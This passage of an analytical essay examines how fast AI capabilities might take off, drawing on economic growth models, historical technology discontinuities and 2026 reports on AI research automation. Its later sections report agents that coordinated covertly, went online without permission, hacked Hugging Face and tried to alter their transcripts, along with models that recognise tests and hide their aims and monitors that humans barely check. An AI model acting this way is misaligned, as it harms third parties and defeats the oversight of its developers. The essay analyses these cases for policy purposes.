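Christiano disagreed in a comment on Garfinkel's essay. He accepted that much of the ancient data is worthless, but pointed out that discarding it removes evidence against steady acceleration as well as evidence for it. A model with three separate modes also has more numbers to adjust, so it ought to fit better. He thinks it fits terribly for the period since 1500, when the data are most reliable.

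Roodman concedes in his reply to Garfinkel that it is quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and he gives significant weight to the possibility that the episodes are over. But he notes that episodes don't rule out an explosion. Hanson's next mode would double output within days or weeks, and a still faster mode could follow soon after, so a series of jumps could also end in a singularity. Whether growth follows a smooth curve or a few jumps therefore matters less for the size of any future acceleration than for how much warning people would get. On Roodman's curve, growth would pass through 10 and 20 per cent a year on the way up, while a sharp switch like the one to farming might skip those rates.

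### Jumps in single technologies

Usable records exist for many more technologies than economic revolutions. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for abrupt jumps in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, a new machine that reaches 800 today has added 200 units. That is 100 years' worth of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years.

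The survey found a jump of more than ten years in 20 of the trends and one of more than a hundred years in 15. Many of these depended on poor data or an unclear earlier trend. Only ten events produced a jump of more than a hundred years that clearly departed from the earlier trend, and they affected 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent.

The 32 per cent figure is much too high to apply to technology in general, because the researchers picked technologies that people thought might have improved abruptly and then chose measures likely to show it. A comment on *a prior for technological discontinuities* explains that the figure is the share of already strong candidates that passed the final checks. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound.

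The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if earlier growth in ship size was exponential, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if it was hyperbolic. Garfinkel and Roodman disagree because of the same ambiguity, though the data on ships are far better than the data they use.

A large jump does not always matter much. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the height of structures, and it changed very little outside Paris. Penicillin did not put the decline in American syphilis deaths even ten years ahead of its trend.

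### Explosives, aeroplanes and chess programs

Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a jump that mattered. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) compares the best explosives of each period with TNT, which releases about 4.2 megajoules per kilogram.

| Year | Power per kilogram, compared with TNT | Energy per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | less than 2 times | less than 8.4 megajoules |
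| 1945 | 4,500 times | about 19,000 megajoules |
| 1960 | 5 million times | about 21 million megajoules |

The 1945 figure is based on the weight of the whole bomb. The one dropped on Nagasaki weighed about 4.7 tonnes and exploded with the force of some 21,000 tonnes of TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. If the earlier trend was exponential, chemical explosives had been improving by only about 0.11 per cent a year, which is partly why the jump equals so many years of progress. Progress stayed fast afterwards, averaging about 60 per cent a year from 1945 to 1960.

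The change looks much smaller when measured by the cost of explosive power. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* uses an estimate of $25 million for each early bomb, or about $1,200 per tonne of TNT equivalent, and finds this comparable to the cost of ordinary explosives. By 1950, when the stockpile had passed 100 weapons, nuclear bombing was about ten times cheaper than firebombing. A gradualist can conclude that even this jump in technology took several years to lower costs substantially. But a government facing a bomb that a single aircraft could carry had little reason to care about its cost per tonne, and an AI that could threaten a state might likewise matter long before it was cheap.

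Researchers also disagree about what caused the jump. Physicists mostly came to think such a weapon was plausible around 1939, and the United States then spent the equivalent of roughly 1 per cent of a year's output on building it within a few years. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* asks whether the sudden progress came from physics or from the sudden spending. If money was the main cause, AI is less likely to repeat the jump, because companies have been raising their spending on it for years. If it was physics, a history of heavy spending gives no such reassurance, since a chain reaction needs a critical mass however much anyone has spent. (Yudkowsky's comparison of AI with the Chicago pile concerns a different kind of abruptness, as Grace points out. It is about how quickly one pile goes from inert to highly reactive.)

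Aeroplanes improved gradually by one measure and abruptly by another. Between 1903 and 1976, the airspeed record jumped more than ten years ahead of trend only once, when the British Fairey Delta 2 put it 19 years ahead in 1956. The trend then steepened from 16 to 129 miles per hour a year. But the airspeed record begins with the first powered flight, so it can't show how abrupt that flight was. The speed at which an army could have delivered a weapon across the Atlantic jumped 351 years ahead of trend in 1919, when an aeroplane first crossed the ocean without stopping. Aircraft had improved steadily for 16 years, but they didn't affect that record until they could fly far enough to make the crossing.

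The aeroplane example is good evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that a technology can be nearly finished and still have no effect on some measures. It also supports Christiano's view, because people could see the weaker aeroplanes improving, and armies had already used them in a world war.

Computer chess had no comparable jump. The rating of the best program in the Swedish Chess Computer Association's tests was never more than ten years ahead of its trend between 1984 and 2018. In that time, programs went from losing to the best human players to beating all of them. The trend in image recognition also shows no ten-year jump in 2012, when a program called AlexNet led many researchers to take up deep learning. However, AI Impacts had only two years of earlier competition results to compare AlexNet with.

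None of these records rules out a fast takeoff without a discontinuity. After 1956, the airspeed record rose eight times as fast as before, and most of that gain came from the steeper trend, not from the jump. A survey that counts only jumps would miss an AI trend that became eight times as steep.

### When the cause of a trend changes

Forecasters take an "outside view" when they predict a case from the record of similar cases, and an "inside view" when they reason from the details of the case itself. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that the outside view works only while the underlying causes stay the same. For example, a student can reasonably expect to finish her thesis about as late as earlier students did, because she works in much the same way. When the causes change, Yudkowsky recommends a "weak inside view", which means predicting the direction of change from the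 new causes without claiming to know dates or amounts. He thinks AI calls for this approach because every trend in the historical record depended on human brains that stayed much the same.

Accelerating trends can stop, as a 1960 population forecast shows. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to 2,000 years of population estimates, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The exact date was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday and the calculation had a margin of five and a half years either way. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, reports that the curve stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. It failed because people chose to have fewer children, so extra wealth no longer led to extra people, as Kremer's loop requires.

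Yudkowsky's rule explains this failure well, but it doesn't always imply faster change, since here the new cause slowed growth. The rule also suggests how AI could bring the acceleration back. A company can turn revenue into more AI workers without waiting for anyone to be born, and if those workers produce ideas as people do, more revenue would again lead to more ideas. This is a better argument for explosive growth than Roodman's curve alone, because it gives a reason why growth should return to the curve after decades below it.

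Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that new abstractions are easy to invent and hard to check, so people should test them on familiar cases with plenty of data before relying on them for something as remote as superintelligence. Economists have tested their ideas about growth on many countries and industries, but nobody had tested Yudkowsky's ideas about self-improving minds. This is a strong reason to distrust any precise forecast based on Yudkowsky's concepts, but a weaker objection to the simpler claim that an old trend may not survive a change in its cause. The failure of von Foerster's forecast and many others supports that claim.

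Hanson's own extrapolation doesn't fully meet his standard, because it relies on only two earlier speed-ups. In the final version of his paper, he writes that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. He also reasons from causes when he picks machine intelligence as the likely trigger, arguing that people could build workers faster than they can raise them and that the cost of computing falls much faster than the economy grows. Some of Yudkowsky's ideas have meanwhile become easier to test. METR's measurements at Anthropic are an early check on how much AI speeds up its own development, and they come from the process both men were trying to predict.

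A base rate is most useful where direct evidence is missing. AI Impacts found about one large, clear jump per thousand years for each trend it studied, which gives a 1 per cent chance of one in any particular measure of AI over ten years. The selection of cases makes this figure too high, but many of the years in the survey come from centuries with little organised research, which makes it too low for a field as busy as AI. Evidence about AI itself can also change the estimate considerably. Suppose a sign of an approaching threshold is ten times as likely to appear when a jump is coming as when it isn't. Finding one such sign would raise the chance from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, and finding two independent ones would raise it to about 50 per cent.

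The base rate for accelerations of the whole economy depends almost entirely on whether one counts by years or by doublings of the economy. Two transitions in two million years is a chance of 0.001 per cent per decade. But Hanson counts only 26 doublings in that time, nine by foraging, seven by farming and ten by industry up to 2008. Two transitions in 26 doublings is about 8 per cent per doubling. At today's growth rate of 3 per cent, that is about 3 per cent per decade, more than 3,000 times the rate from counting by years. Counting by doublings makes more sense if new modes of growth come from accumulated ideas and resources, as Hanson and Kremer suppose, because the world now adds more of both in a decade than foragers did in thousands of years.

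## What gradual growth would change in practice

A slow rise in AI capabilities would give people much more time to act than a sudden jump. Gradualists expect it to bring warnings before the most dangerous systems exist, a chance to learn from the failures of weaker systems, time to change laws, and several capable competitors instead of one. A sudden jump would remove most of these benefits, and even a smooth rise could do so if AI improved a great deal while people were still reacting.

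### Warnings and lessons from weaker systems

An incident at OpenAI in 2026 was the kind of warning gradualists expect. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into the company Hugging Face to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their work. OpenAI published an account in July, and outside researchers published theirs in August. On 30 September the president of METR gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident and similar risks across the industry.

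The testimony came two or three months after OpenAI's account. If AI capability doubles every year, the newest systems improve by 12 to 19 per cent in that time, and the lesson still applies to them. If it doubles every month, they become four to eight times as capable, and the senators are studying an obsolete system. After a sudden jump, there might be no comparable failure to study. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* similarly argues that bigger jumps between releases would leave society no chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful AI.

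Even if AI improves gradually, developers can draw the wrong conclusions from weaker systems. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the testing organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) warn that AI models are getting better at recognising tests and hiding their aims. Standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned (pursuing goals their developers don't intend). A run of good results could therefore mean that models are safer, or only that they are better at passing tests. A slow takeoff gives developers more time to find out which is true.

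### The arithmetic of a lead

If two companies follow the same path and one is some months ahead, the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by a factor of

2^(lead / doubling time).

The same formula gives the growth in capability during any other delay, such as the time a government takes to pass a law.

| Delay | Capability doubles every year | Every three months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
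| Three-month lead over a rival | 1.2 | 2 | 8 |
| Four-month lead over a rival | 1.3 | 2.5 | 16 |
| A year between official assessments | 2 | 16 | 4,096 |
| Two years to pass a law and bring it into force | 4 | 256 | 16.8 million |

The last figure isn't a forecast, because software would probably reach its limits first. If the rough 100,000-fold estimate mentioned earlier is right, there is room for about 17 doublings, and monthly doubling would use them up seven months before the law took effect.

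A leader's advantage in efficiency can also grow without a jump in either company's progress, even if the rival stays the same number of months behind. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months and each later one takes 25 per cent less time than the one before. A rival follows the same curve three months behind. After six months the leader's software is 1.45 times as efficient as the rival's, after 18 months 2.7 times, and after 21 months 5.3 times.

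An eightfold lead in efficiency doesn't make a developer eight times as powerful as its rivals. It lets the leader run eight times as many AI workers on the same chips, so a rival with eight times as many chips can match it. The extra workers also duplicate one another's efforts, so with λ at 0.6, eight times as many do only 3.5 times as much research. Rivals can also copy the leader's ideas and hire away its staff. Chan and colleagues suggest that the spread of technology could help preserve checks on power, and cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four months. That gap is reassuring if capability doubles every year, but much less so if it doubles every month.

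Having several competitors also creates dangers. A state might hope to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and Chan and colleagues warn that its rivals could threaten or attack it first. Gradual growth would give the rivals more time to negotiate, although they could also become more afraid during that time.

### Time for institutions

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine all the technological and political change of the last century squeezed into ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led to a much riskier course.

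MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that speeding up technology is like slowing down everything that doesn't speed up with it. A tenfold acceleration would be like living through the last century's technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

A slower takeoff helps most where defence depends on physical work. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, as Chan and colleagues point out, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. In cybersecurity, attack and defence are both largely digital and may keep pace with each other. Chan and colleagues also note that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish. Even in a takeoff lasting several years, governments might have to start work on these safeguards before most voters saw the need.

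### Larger effects, sooner

A slow takeoff can be more disruptive in its early years than a fast one. If Christiano is right that weaker but valuable AI systems will come before superintelligence, they will transform much of the economy before it arrives.

If superintelligence arrives in five years and AI has little effect until then, output might grow by 3 per cent a year, for a total of 16 per cent. If AI's effects build gradually over the same period, growth might run at 3, 5, 8, 13 and 21 per cent, leaving output 60 per cent higher. People would have more warning in the gradual case, but part of that warning would be disruption already under way, including lost jobs and new weapons. They might also have less than five years, because useful weaker AI speeds up AI research. Someone who becomes convinced that takeoff will be slow therefore has reason to expect serious disruption earlier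 than they did before.

### Why slow does not mean safe

People can lose control of a process in small steps, each of which makes sense at the time. Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff" to describe AI companies delegating their research to agents. The companies hand over the work first, then the checking, and finally the decisions about what to study and release. Senior staff still make the most important decisions, but people now do very little of the checking. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts per thousand, so people read at most about one in a million.

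Amdahl's law explains why companies keep automating. Anthropic has reported that sessions with its Claude models spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person. Without that waiting, the same work would take a fifth of the time. As more steps are automated, the remaining human steps take up a larger share of the total time, and a company that keeps them risks falling behind one that doesn't.

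Pistillo and colleagues argue that this could be dangerous even without an intelligence explosion. A misaligned agent that did enough of the training and testing could pass its aims on to its successors. The process may also be hard to reverse. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers who stop doing hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Automation in government could also reduce the number of people whose cooperation a would-be dictator needs.

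Managers routinely delegate work without losing control of it, and agents leave far more detailed records than human employees do. Automated monitors can also watch agents continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with people. If the monitors work, it may be enough for human reviewers to read one transcript in a million. But Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of how well those reviewers catch what the monitors miss.

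Safety research may also fall behind at any speed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* says that AI may speed up safety research less than capability research because safety is harder to measure. Suppose AI makes capability research twice as fast and safety research 1.5 times as fast. After five years, capability research will have made ten years' worth of progress and safety research seven and a half. If the speed-ups are tenfold and 7.5-fold, the same gap opens after one year. The slower case is safer only if people use the extra four years, for example to move more researchers into safety or to pass laws. AI might help safety research more than this example assumes, since AI systems have already beaten human experts on one safety research problem.

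People can also see a warning and carry on. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Less than two months later, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported METR's finding that his company had roughly doubled its pace. He made his appeal in the middle of METR's assessment, so the finding doesn't show that he ignored his own advice. A company that slows down alone may lose its lead. According to The Decoder, Anthropic wants the world to have the option of a verifiable pause, which would address that problem if governments could agree on how to check it.

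### Fast inside the laboratory, slow outside

The four benefits are weakest when AI improves quickly inside companies and affects the outside world slowly. Progress that looks smooth to a company's staff can then look abrupt to everyone else. Suppose a company's AI doubles in capability every month, and the company releases a new model every six months, three months after finishing it. On release day the public model is an eighth as capable as the best internal one, and just before the next release it is 1/512 as capable. Each release is 64 times as capable as the last. If capability doubles once a year on the same release schedule, each release is 1.4 times as capable as the last, and the best internal model is never more than 1.7 times as capable as the public one.

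Outsiders would see product launches, revenue and chip orders, but not the strongest models or how much of the research those models were doing. Slow adoption could keep economic growth looking normal. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this requires direct evidence from inside companies.

Without that evidence, even well-informed people can misjudge the pace. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while METR estimated about two times. The public gets most of its information from the companies, and Chan and Huamani report that the American government has encouraged them to police themselves on safety.

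Outsiders might learn of a hidden takeoff through an accident. Pistillo and colleagues say that the year's first real-world incidents in which companies temporarily lost control of agents all began with AI the companies were using internally.

### What companies could report

Several proposals from 2026 would give governments earlier evidence:

- **Generation time.** *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that governments require companies to report how long each turn of the feedback loop takes, especially for a model's main training and its later reinforcement learning. A fall from six months to two would be a warning even if benchmark scores still looked ordinary. It wouldn't show how much each turn improved the AI.
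- **The share of research that is automated.** Sarma and colleagues propose that governments reconsider their plans if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. The definition matters a great deal. At Anthropic, AI led 26 per cent of the work by August, but it did large parts of the job, or more, in over 90 per cent. The alarm has therefore either gone off already or is about halfway to doing so. Pistillo and colleagues would have companies report the level of automation for each type of task and identify any line of research in which AI leads every task.
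- **Spending.** Chan and colleagues want to know how companies divide their research budgets between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI workers. These figures would improve estimates of r and help to show whether a shortage of compute is holding research back.
- **Safety compared with capability.** *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that companies track whether AI is speeding up their safety teams as much as the others, starting with staff surveys and tests of what AI can do in each kind of research.
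- **Whether oversight works.** Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting deliberate flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. American airport security already tests its staff by adding images of fake weapons to their X-ray screens. Companies could also report how long they take to deal with a problem. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and staff kept reading 50 a week, they would need almost two years.

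Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They also understand why companies hesitate to share such figures, since a company that does so alone may help its competitors or attract regulators. Confidential reports to a government would avoid part of this problem, including the need for redactions like those in METR's public report. Officials could then publish totals for the whole industry. Chan and colleagues also suggest placing independent auditors inside the companies, as American regulators do at nuclear plants.

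The figures would also make stronger rules possible. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists examples such as compulsory pauses at set levels of capability and a limit on how much capability may rise in a month. A monthly limit would set a minimum doubling time. If that minimum were a year, a three-month lead would mean an advantage of at most about 1.2 times in capability, and a law that took two years to pass would apply to systems at most four times as capable as those it was written for.
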